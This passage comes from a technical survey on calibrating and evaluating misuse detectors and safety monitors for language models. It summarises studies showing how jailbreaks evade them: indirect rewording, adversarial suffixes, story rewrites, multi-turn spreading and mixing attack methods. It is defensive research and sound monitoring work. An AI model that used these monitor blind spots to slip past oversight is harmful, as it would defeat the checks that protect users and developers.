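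Setting a fixed FPR budget does not require a base rate. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) notes that this approach and minimizing expected loss both lead to a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, and differ only in how they choose it. The budget still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and this ratio depends on the base rate. In the table, at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an FPR of 0.1% is the best choice if a miss is about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it is the best choice only if a miss is about 130 times as bad.

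*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) describes a classifier for reviewing logged conversations that lets each team set its own limit on the false positive rate. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe items, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the next best model caught 66.1%. Prompted reasoning models did much worse under this limit than without it, because their probabilities clustered near 0 or 1 and left few usable thresholds.

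The last response is to rank conversations by score and send reviewers the highest-scoring ones, up to the number they can read. *Technical Note* (2011) calls this a rate-fixed threshold, since the developer sets the flag rate and the threshold follows. Its weakness is that the workload stays the same when the amount of misuse changes. If misuse rose to 1,000 cases per million conversations, reviewers who read 500 per million could catch at most half of it. If there were no misuse, they would still read 500 harmless conversations per million. A developer can avoid some of that waste by also setting a minimum score, below which a conversation is not worth a reviewer's time.

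Sometimes reviewers' capacity determines the threshold, regardless of theory. Stamatis and colleagues ran their model four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, and sent a conversation to clinicians if any run flagged it and Ash's own safety classifier had not. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for the next 10,000 conversations, from December, the team required flags from at least three of the four runs. The number of flagged conversations fell from 576 to 224. The new rule would have excluded 318 of the September conversations, which had only one or two flags, and none of these was a case where a user at risk had received no crisis resources. That still allows a failure rate of up to 0.94% among such conversations.

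A fixed false positive rate or a capacity limit is a more practical starting point for a developer with few confirmed cases, because neither requires a probability of misuse for each conversation. The developer can still use the expected-loss calculation to check whether the threshold implies a reasonable weight for a miss relative to a false alarm across the plausible base rates.

### When the score itself is uncertain

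A threshold is an estimate, and a developer can put an interval around it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the calibration set, with replacement, and recalculating the threshold. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated thresholds form the interval. Bootstrapping works poorly for very low FPRs, because no new sample can contain a score higher than the highest one in the set. An interval based on the ranks of the scores is safer. With 10,000 independent harmless scores, the threshold that would give an FPR of exactly 0.1% lies between the 18th-highest and the 5th-highest score with about 95% confidence.

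Training adds uncertainty that neither interval covers. A probe starts from random numbers, and a different start produces a different probe, which may score the same conversation differently. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Compared with the middle-ranked probe, this reduced the weighted error on test data by 0.008 on average, though the median reduction was 0.003. Changing the type of probe mattered more. The best type had an error of 0.025, while a simple linear probe had an error of 0.064. The probe with the lowest validation error was often much worse on the test data than the best of the 100.

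They also used bootstrapping to compare types of probe. They repeatedly drew 100 training runs of each type, picked the best of each on validation data, and recorded which had the lower test error. Their selected probe beat the simple linear probe every time. It beat a probe designed by an automated search 51% of the time, so the data gave no reason to prefer either.

Two probes can have the same FPR and recall and still flag different conversations. A developer can find these cases by scoring traffic with several trained copies of a probe and noting which conversations only some copies flag. A single probe's decision on them depends partly on chance, so a second check is more useful than a more precise threshold.

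### Sending the uncertain middle to a stronger checker

A cascade can use two thresholds. The system lets a conversation pass if the cheap detector's score is at or below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to a stronger, more expensive checker. Kramár and colleagues describe a simple version that places the two thresholds at equal distances above and below the original threshold, and a more general version that tries many pairs on validation data and keeps those with the lowest error for each level of spending.

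The costs show why equal distances are a poor choice for rare misuse. Suppose a check costs 0.01 units, a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 1,000, and the checker is always right. Checking a conversation has a lower expected cost than letting it pass when the probability of misuse is above 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. It has a lower expected cost than flagging the conversation outright when that probability is below 99%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the lower threshold is at a likelihood ratio of 1 and the upper one is at about 10 million. Almost no conversation reaches the upper threshold, so the cheap detector should rarely flag anything without a check, and its main use is to select the conversations the checker can skip.

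With the score distributions from the table, the checker would receive about 2.3% of the traffic, including 97.7% of the misuse. The total cost per million conversations would be about 460 units, compared with 2,800 for the best single threshold. If the checker instead had a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1% on the conversations it received, the cost would be about 1,700. The cost could be higher still if the checker tends to make mistakes on the same conversations as the first detector.

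Misuse that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the checker, so a developer also has to audit conversations that score below it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI use might undermine people's own judgment, included such an audit. A small Claude model screened conversations, and a larger one classified those that remained. To test the screener, the study ran both models on the same 5,000 conversations. The screener removed 78% of them, including 12% of those that the larger model rated as moderate or severe. Because both models rated every conversation in the test, the results needed no weights. But the test measured the screener's recall only against the larger model's ratings, so the 12% doesn't include cases that both models missed.

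## Experiments: how far red-team examples stand in for real misuse

Most developers have too few confirmed cases to estimate recall well, so many use red-team positives instead, which are examples of misuse that human testers or automated attackers produce. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, and an automated attacker can produce thousands of examples. That many positives make the confidence interval for recall very narrow.

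However, that interval describes recall on the red team's examples. Recall on real misuse is a weighted average over the different kinds of misuse:

recall = w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of real misuse that belongs to the first kind and R₁ is the detector's recall on that kind, and likewise for the other kinds. A red team chooses its own weights and gives no weight to kinds it did not think of. Its examples of a given kind may also score differently from real ones.

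### How manufactured examples differ from real ones

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes one way to generate synthetic misuse. A language model uses a content policy to generate 10 users and 200 scenarios, half of which the policy would block. It then writes 15 conversations for each combination, up to a maximum of 60,000. The users are deliberately ambiguous, but the instructions tell the model to avoid grey areas in the scenarios, and the assistant in a blocked conversation always complies. Real misuse often involves dual-use requests, which are grey areas, and real assistants refuse many harmful requests. A detector can therefore do well on these conversations without learning to handle difficult cases.

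*Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that public benchmarks of harmful requests rely on overtly harmful wording that real attackers rarely use. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that attackers often split a difficult task into queries that each look harmless.

Testing a detector on more examples from the same generator does not reveal how those examples differ from real misuse. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which produces harmful text by altering a model's activations, warns that detectors may learn quirks of the generated text, such as its length or lack of variety. It recommends validating detectors on an independent collection of real harmful content.

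*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how well probes transfer between kinds of conversation. The probes were trained to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction, and each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, first with synthetic conversations and then with conversations from existing data sets.

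| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, existing data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The synthetic conversations made the different kinds of harmful reply look more alike than they were. A developer who tested only on synthetic data would overestimate how well a probe handles an unfamiliar kind.

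Checkervarty also found that a probe needed only about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of a given kind to achieve half of its possible improvement on that kind. A few examples of a kind missing from the training data can therefore improve the probe more than hundreds of a kind already covered. Kramár and colleagues similarly concluded that their Gemini probes needed both diverse training data and a suitable architecture to generalize broadly.

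### A probe tested on red-team and deployment data

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested one detector on both manufactured and deployment data. They built the Iris Cyber Probe for Beam, a language model from their employer, Reflection AI. At every token (a word or part of a word), the probe reads Beam's activations and updates the session's score for harmful cybersecurity activity.

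The probe's training set contained 52,387 traces. A trace is the full record of an AI agent's session, including the user's messages and the agent's reasoning and tool use. Of the traces, 27,994 came from deployment, 17,212 from an automated red team, and 7,181 from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. The red team was an AI agent that received a goal and a description of an environment, such as a power plant's server, and tried to get a target model to pursue the goal. It could change its approach after a refusal or return to an earlier point in the session and try again.

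A trace with a harmful goal may still contain harmless passages, because the target may refuse. Alfano and colleagues therefore used a language model to split each trace into passages and a model judge to label each one by answering a fixed series of policy questions. When an answer was uncertain, the judge moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers to the end. If the outcomes differed, the passage stayed unlabeled and was excluded from both the training signal and the test. This happened to fewer than 0.1% of the user requests and model responses in the test traces, so the exclusions could hardly have changed the results.

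Errors in the judge's labels are more of a concern, because the same procedure labeled the training and test data. If the judge consistently labels a kind of misuse as harmless, the test would not count the probe's failure to flag it as a miss. Alfano and colleagues read some of the probe's apparent false alarms, which were passages it flagged but the judge had labeled harmless. In traces that also contained harmful passages, many of these appeared to be harmful, which suggests that the judge had mislabeled them.

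#### Setting the threshold

The probe has separate thresholds for users' requests and for the model's assistance, because harmless passages of the two types have different score distributions. Alfano and colleagues first found the threshold for each type that flagged a target share of harmless passages, either 1% or 5%. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount, so that at most that share of 3,846 harmless validation traces would set off any alarm. They calibrated on whole traces because a single false alarm can interrupt a session.

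At the threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless test traces. The difference from the 5% target could easily be chance. If the traces were independent, the limited number of validation traces would give the false positive rate a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, and measuring the rate on 3,454 test traces would add a second random error of about the same size.

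The 93.1% is recall per passage. Recall per trace is 94.1%, counting a harmful trace as caught if it set off at least one alarm. In 28% of harmful traces, however, the first alarm came after the first harmful passage, when the model might already have provided some help.

#### Results by source

The overall figures hide large differences between the sources of the test traces.

| Source | Recall, 1% setting | Recall, 5% setting | FPR, 1% setting | FPR, 5% setting |
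|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red team | 92.1% | 97.8% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 92.5% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

Recall here is the share of harmful traces with at least one alarm. The 19.3% is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly nine points, but deployment traces were clearly harder to catch than the automated red team's. Recall was about 5 points lower on deployment traces at the 5% setting and 19 points lower at the 1% setting. When misuse is rare, detectors need false positive rates far below 1%, and the gap may be wider there.

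A developer with only the red team's traces would also have underestimated the false-alarm rate. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged harmless deployment traces about six times as often as harmless red-team traces.

Even the deployment figures do not measure recall on live traffic. Of the 3,277 deployment traces in the test, 1,459 (45%) contained a harmful passage. Ordinary traffic would contain far less misuse, so someone probably selected these traces. If an earlier detector helped select them, any misuse it missed would be missing from this test too.

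Alfano and colleagues also measured how well a probe trained on red-team traces works on other data. They trained one probe only on the red team's traces and another on a mixture of all the sources, using about the same number of passages for each. They reported the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%, which converts to the average recall over that range.

| Training data | Average recall on red-team traces | Average recall on deployment and vendor traces |
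|---|---|---|
| Red team only | 88% | 43% |
| Mixture | 87% | 69% |

Using the mixture barely hurt performance on red-team traces and raised recall on the others by 26 points. Tests within the red team's own data showed little sign of this gap. Alfano and colleagues trained on one kind of red-team data and tested on another, for example training on simulated software tools and testing on real ones, or training on direct requests and testing on adversarial ones. The score changed very little in five of the six tests and modestly in the sixth. From these results, a developer could have wrongly concluded that the probe would transfer well to deployment.

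#### Results on outside data

Alfano and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to 3,217 harmless coding sessions from elsewhere, some of them a million tokens long. The probe flagged 0.56% of the sessions at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. These rates are about a tenth of the targets, probably because many of the harmless validation traces dealt with cybersecurity. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a recall of 92.5%, a false-positive rate of 0.56% would still produce about 600 false alarms for every true one.

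The probe caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful questions about cybersecurity and flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless ones at the 5% setting. These questions were short and isolated, whereas the probe had been trained mostly on long agent sessions. Its recall was 14 points lower than on harmful passages in the main test, although the harmful examples in both tests concerned cyberattacks.

The last test replayed attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had carried out against Beam. The attacker made 15,507 attempts at 88 harmful goals, and 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. The probe flagged 1,195 of the successes by the end of Beam's response, which left 87 unflagged and reduced the success rate to 0.56%. It flagged most of them before the response began.

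This result probably overstates the protection, because the attacker had learned to get past Beam, not past the probe. An attacker who noticed which attempts the probe blocked could make more attempts like the 87 that succeeded. An attacker can also keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 goals, or 18%. Gray Swan had also supplied some of the probe's training traces, so these attacks may have resembled the training data more than an unrelated attacker's would.

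### Recall on the requests a model would answer

Recall on a benchmark gives the same weight to harmful requests that the model would refuse and those it would answer. Flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm in that conversation, but if the detector misses one that the model answers, the user gets help with it.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured recall on each kind separately. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one in indirect, direct and blunt versions. For a fraud against an elderly neighbor, the indirect version might be a question about how a character in a story would do it, while the blunt version might be a request for a plan to rob someone and get away with it. Two language models, one of which had also done most of the rewriting,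 checked that all three versions were requests for the same thing.

Two people checked a sample of 100 sets of three. One judged that all three versions had the same meaning in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They usually agreed on which version was the most indirect, but they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The comparison between indirect and direct wording is therefore more reliable than the one between direct and blunt wording.

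Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. Karne's graders judged the answers against the original request and rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of these (86%), so most of the indirect requests were not just milder questions.

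Karne then tested seven detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Four read only the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three used Gemma's activations. Two were probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compared a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows their results on indirect requests.

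| Detector | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every detector caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. The two probes had AUROCs above 0.9 but caught only about a fifth of the answered requests. With direct wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of all requests, which might look acceptable on a benchmark, but only 35% of the 71 that Gemma answered.

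The answered and refused requests in the table are different requests, so Gemma might answer the less serious ones while the detectors flag the more serious ones. Karne split the text detectors' results into eight categories of harm, and the gap appeared in all eight when the four detectors' results were combined. It did not appear for every detector in every category. WildGuard, for example, caught slightly more of the answered cybersecurity requests than the refused ones, though there were only 37 such requests in total.

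An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations supports another explanation, that detectors treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average shift in activations when wording changes from indirect to blunt. Adding that shift to the activations for answered indirect requests, without changing their text, raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. If Gemma's refusals also depend on blunt wording, the detectors will tend to miss the same requests that Gemma answers.

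#### Attempts to close the gap

Lowering the thresholds caught more of the answered requests, but even at an FPR of 10%, every detector still had higher recall on refused requests than on answered ones. Combining two detectors did not help much. When Karne limited each pair to an FPR of 1% and flagged a request if either detector did, no pair beat the best single detector. Averaging the two scores helped for one pair out of 21. The other pairs added little because detectors tended to miss the same requests.

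Retraining worked better. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 requests and reset its threshold to an FPR of 1%. Recall on unseen indirect requests that had been answered rose from 24% to 98%. But the detector also flagged 16% of harmless prompts when Karne reworded them indirectly, because all the indirect text in its training data had been harmful. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data reduced that to 1.1%, with recall at 89%. Average recall on 24 other benchmarks rose from 44% before any retraining to 55%.

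A detector trained on red-team examples may learn to recognize the red team's style instead of the misuse if only the harmful examples have that style. The developer can fix this by having the red team write harmless requests in the same style.

#### Changing the harmless data

Karne also reset the thresholds on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. The original thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the collection's harmless prompts, so keeping the FPR at 1% required stricter thresholds. The table shows how many of the 344 requests each detector missed with each threshold. Gemma refused these requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each.

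| Detector | Missed, WildChat threshold | Missed, LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |

The attention probe's catches fell from 85 of the 344 requests to 16, even though the harmful requests, the detectors and the target FPR stayed the same. Recall at "a 1% FPR" therefore means little unless the developer also says which harmless traffic the 1% was measured on. The gpt-oss-safeguard figures are less certain than the others because its scores bunch so close to 1 that between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed between runs.

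#### How far the result applies

Recall on answered requests depends on the model as well as the detector. Karne repeated the test of the four text detectors with another model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the 647 indirect requests. The gap in recall between refused and answered requests was smaller than in the first test, and for gpt-oss-safeguard it almost disappeared on indirect requests. But the best detector still missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B refused when they were worded bluntly and answered when the wording was softer.

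Alarms on refused requests can still help a provider that reviews accounts, because repeated refused requests may reveal what a user is trying to do. A refused request can also succeed on a later attempt, since Karne sampled only eight responses. For a detector meant to block harmful answers, though, recall on answered requests is the better measure. A developer can calculate it for any set of red-team requests by running them through the model and having a judge label the responses.

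Karne's requests are also manufactured. A language model rewrote them, and all were single messages in English. The study shows that wording strongly affects recall, but not how often real misusers phrase their requests indirectly.

### Detecting a method the red team never tried

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) held out one of eleven jailbreak methods at a time and tried to detect when attackers began using it. They repeated this across four target models, two sets of harmful requests and several random splits of the data, for 330 tests in all.

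The detectors use conformal p-values calibrated on attacks instead of harmless traffic. Each new attack prompt gets one p-value for each known method, based on how far the target model's activations lie from those that the method usually produces. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from that method. One detector averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits poorly for three prompts in a row. Another accumulates evidence over the whole history.

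Qian and colleagues set the thresholds using only known methods. On validation data, they allowed alarms in at most 1% of streams that used a single known method and at most 5% of streams that switched between two. They then tested streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the held-out method halfway through. The short-window detector detected the new method in 46% of streams, and the one that used the whole history detected it in 65%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 test streams that used a single known method.

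Whether the detectors noticed a new method depended almost entirely on how much it differed from known ones. Across the eleven methods, the short-window detector's success rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the method's distance from its nearest known relative. The detector cannot distinguish a new method from a known one if both produce the same activations. An ordinary jailbreak detector may still catch such a method because it resembles a known one, but the lack of an alarm from the detectors tested here does not show that it will.

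Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks through two existing jailbreak detectors, with and without the new alarm. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. On their own, the jailbreak detectors intercepted 40% and 30% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the alarm raised these figures by 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming escalation always prevents a harmful answer.

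The false-alarm rates in this study are not comparable with the others in this section, because the streams contained only attack prompts. The low rates mean that the detectors seldom flagged a known attack as new. They don't measure how often harmless users would trigger an alarm. To use the method, a provider would first have to separate attacks from harmless traffic and group them into streams. Attackers could also interfere with detection by mixing attack methods. When held-out and known attacks alternated every three prompts, the short-window detector gave an alarm in only 8% of the held-out segments, though it detected the new attack method at some point in 61% of streams.

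### What red-team results can and cannot establish

Red-team positives are useful for comparing detectors because every detector faces the same examples, but the comparison holds only for the kind of example tested. On indirect requests that Gemma answered, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 55% and Qwen3Guard 26%, but on direct ones gpt-oss-safeguard caught 39% and Qwen3Guard 69%. In agent sessions, the Iris Cyber Probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same policy, caught 72.7%. On isolated questions, Kimi K3 was slightly better at low false-positive rates. A developer choosing between two detectors should compare them on each kind of misuse separately, because the average depends on how many examples of each kind the red team happened to write.

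Red-team positives are also good for finding gaps. One harmful request that the model answers and the detector misses is enough to show a weakness, however rare such requests are in real traffic. The developer can then add similar examples to the training data and test again on new ones. Failing to find a gap is less conclusive, especially if the red team did not attack the detector itself.

Red-team examples cannot establish recall on real misuse. At its WildChat threshold, WildGuard flagged 54% of Karne's indirect requests, 88% of the direct ones and 99% of the blunt ones. Its recall would be about 61% if 80% of real misuse were indirect and 20% direct, and about 81% if the proportions were reversed. Writing thousands more requests would make the 54% and 88% estimates more precise, but it would not show how much real misuse is indirect and how much is direct.

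A few real cases can help estimate what share of misuse is indirect. Suppose a random audit finds 20 cases of misuse, 15 indirect and 5 direct. The share of indirect misuse is then between 53% and 89%, with 95% confidence. Given WildGuard's recall on each kind, its overall recall would be between about 58% and 70%. Testing WildGuard directly on the 20 cases would give a much wider range, from 39% to 78% if it caught 12 of them. The narrower range depends on two assumptions that 20 cases are too few to check well: that real indirect requests score like the rewritten ones, and that the 20 cases include every important kind of misuse.

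## Experiments: one threshold on different users' traffic

A threshold keeps its false positive rate (FPR) only if new traffic resembles the calibration set, and this remains true after recalibration. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) resets a probe's threshold using stored harmless prompts. This restores the FPR only when the stored prompts come from the same population as the prompts used to set the original threshold.

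If the FPR on new traffic is too high, a developer can calculate whether an unlucky calibration set explains it. Gao did this for the agent benchmark where a threshold meant to give a 10% FPR gave 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same traffic, the chance of at least that many false alarms would have been 0.17%.

### From curated prompts to real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well thresholds transfer for five jailbreak detectors, four of which use a model's internals. One is a linear probe. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, the parameter changes the prompt would cause in training, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. MTK checks, layer by layer, whether a prompt's nearest neighbors in a bank of 1,600 reference prompts are harmless or malicious. The fifth uses only the text's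 perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability. The researchers used all five to guard four older open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna.

They set each threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. The last two columns of the table show average recall over twelve families of attack, first with the Dolly threshold and then with one set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts.

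| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold, four models | Recall on Llama 2, Dolly threshold | Recall on Llama 2, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the measured FPR to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded that. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the size of the calibration set does not explain the gap either.

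Hidden attacks among the prompts counted as harmless could also raise the measured false positive rate. With the Dolly thresholds, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations on WildChat's real-user prompts too, and removing the prompts with obvious jailbreak wording hardly changed the rates. Thresholds set on one of the two real-user collections transferred to the other better than the Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly.

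The high FPRs are partly due to how the detectors were built. MTK's reference bank and the linear probe's training data both include 300 Dolly prompts. The calibration prompts were other prompts from Dolly, so they scored lower than real users' prompts and made the threshold too low. Randomly splitting one collection into training and calibration halves, as the umbrella algorithm does, would not prevent this. The perplexity detector has no reference prompts, so its high FPR must come from the text itself, presumably because real users write less tidily than the people who compile instruction sets.

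### High AUROC, almost no recall

The ToxicChat thresholds brought MTK's FPR down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table shows that average recall also fell, but the differences between attack families are much larger. Some of MTK's results with the new thresholds are below. SAA is an attack that puts a request into a fixed template and adds a string of characters, called a suffix. AutoDAN uses jailbreak templates evolved by an algorithm.

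| Attack | Model | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |

On Llama 2, a slightly lower threshold would have raised the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% and recall on SAA from 11.4% to 100%. In a test with 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, that means 443 attacks but only 11 harmless prompts scored between the two thresholds. If the two sets of scores had been normally distributed with equal spread and the same AUROC, recall would have risen only from about 73% to 79%.

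The AUROC of 0.942 is consistent with this bunching. If every attack had the same score, the AUROC would be the share of harmless prompts below that score, and the remaining 5.8% would be above it. Raising the FPR from 5% to 6% would then take the detector from missing every attack to catching them all. By the same reasoning, about 8% of harmless prompts score higher than the SAA attacks on Llama 3, so a detector with a 5% FPR misses those attacks.

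When scores bunch like this, the chance selection of calibration prompts can determine recall. With 200 calibration prompts, the actual FPR can easily be a percentage point or two away from its 5% target. Two developers using the same detector could therefore get thresholds on opposite sides of the band, and one would catch nearly all SAA attacks while the other caught few.

The SAA prompts in MTK's published data all contain the same underlying request, which might explain the bunching. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore applied the attack to 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without the attack's suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix lowered the scores.

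Adding examples of a missed attack can help detect it but may make other attacks harder to catch. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-style ones and resetting the threshold raised recall on SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average recall on the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

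Other detectors have these gaps too. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had a recall below 20% on at least one sizable attack family despite an AUROC of at least 0.85. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR, the best average recall of any internal detector was 41.6%. All the attacks were published ones that did not target the detectors, so an attacker who adapted to a detector could evade it more often.

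### Longer prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on traffic unlike the data used to set the thresholds. They chose each threshold based on weighted error on short prompts, using harmless traffic unrelated to coding. They then measured the false positive rate on coding prompts, harmless cybersecurity questions, multi-turn conversations, and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They made the longest prompts by attaching whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests. In the attack versions, the harmful request came before, after or in the middle of the code.

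A probe scores every token and then combines those scores into one. The table shows how much the results depended on that step. In some designs, the heads are separately trained scorers whose outputs the probe adds together.

| How the probe combines token scores | FPR, short coding prompts | FPR, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | FPR, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
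| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Highest token for each head, added to a trained attention probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% |
| Highest token for each of 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% |

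A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes a plain average of the probe's token scores. Taking the maximum score instead causes more false alarms on long prompts, because every additional token is another chance of one. A 900,000-token prompt contains 90 stretches of 10,000 tokens. If a probe had an FPR of 0.3% on each stretch, and the stretches were independent, it would flag 24% of harmless prompts of that length.

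The design in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, avoids both problems fairly well. It takes the maximum over short windows, so an isolated odd token has less effect, but a short harmful request can still stand out. Its FPR on long prompts is 1.2% (ten false alarms in 812 prompts, 95% interval 0.6% to 2.3%), so the true rate may be no higher than the 0.7% on short prompts. The figures for security conversations are much rougher. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 conversations.

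Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with a false positive rate of 1.2% and 1.3% of attacks missed, but training took 22 times the resources. Setting a separate, higher threshold for long prompts would take fewer. It might fix the designs that flag too many harmless long prompts, but it wouldn't help designs whose average score barely changes when a prompt contains an attack.

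The selected probe was weaker against disguised attacks. It missed 2.4% of prompts made with existing jailbreaks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The threshold depended heavily on how errors were weighted. An earlier version of the study counted a missed attack a fifth as much as the later one did. At the resulting threshold, the same probe flagged only 0.2% of short coding prompts, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

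#### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alone, the probe had a weighted error of 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. An appendix to the study gives the share as about 3%, which fits that cost better. The error comparison is uncertain because the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues chose the best share using the test data.

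Whether a cascade reduces false alarms also depends on whose traffic it screens. Flash flagged 0.3% of short coding prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, about twice the selected probe's rate on those questions. As a second check, Flash would clear most ordinary programmers but be less reliable for security professionals. The share of traffic in the uncertain band would also vary by user group, so a cascade that fits its computing budget on one product could exceed it on another.

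### Calibrating on windows of traffic

Some misuse is visible only across many queries. In model extraction, an attacker collects a model's answers to thousands of queries and uses them to train a copy. Each query may look ordinary, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, score windows of 1,500 queries. Their detector converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how far the window's vectors are from a batch of past harmless ones:

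distance = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between them

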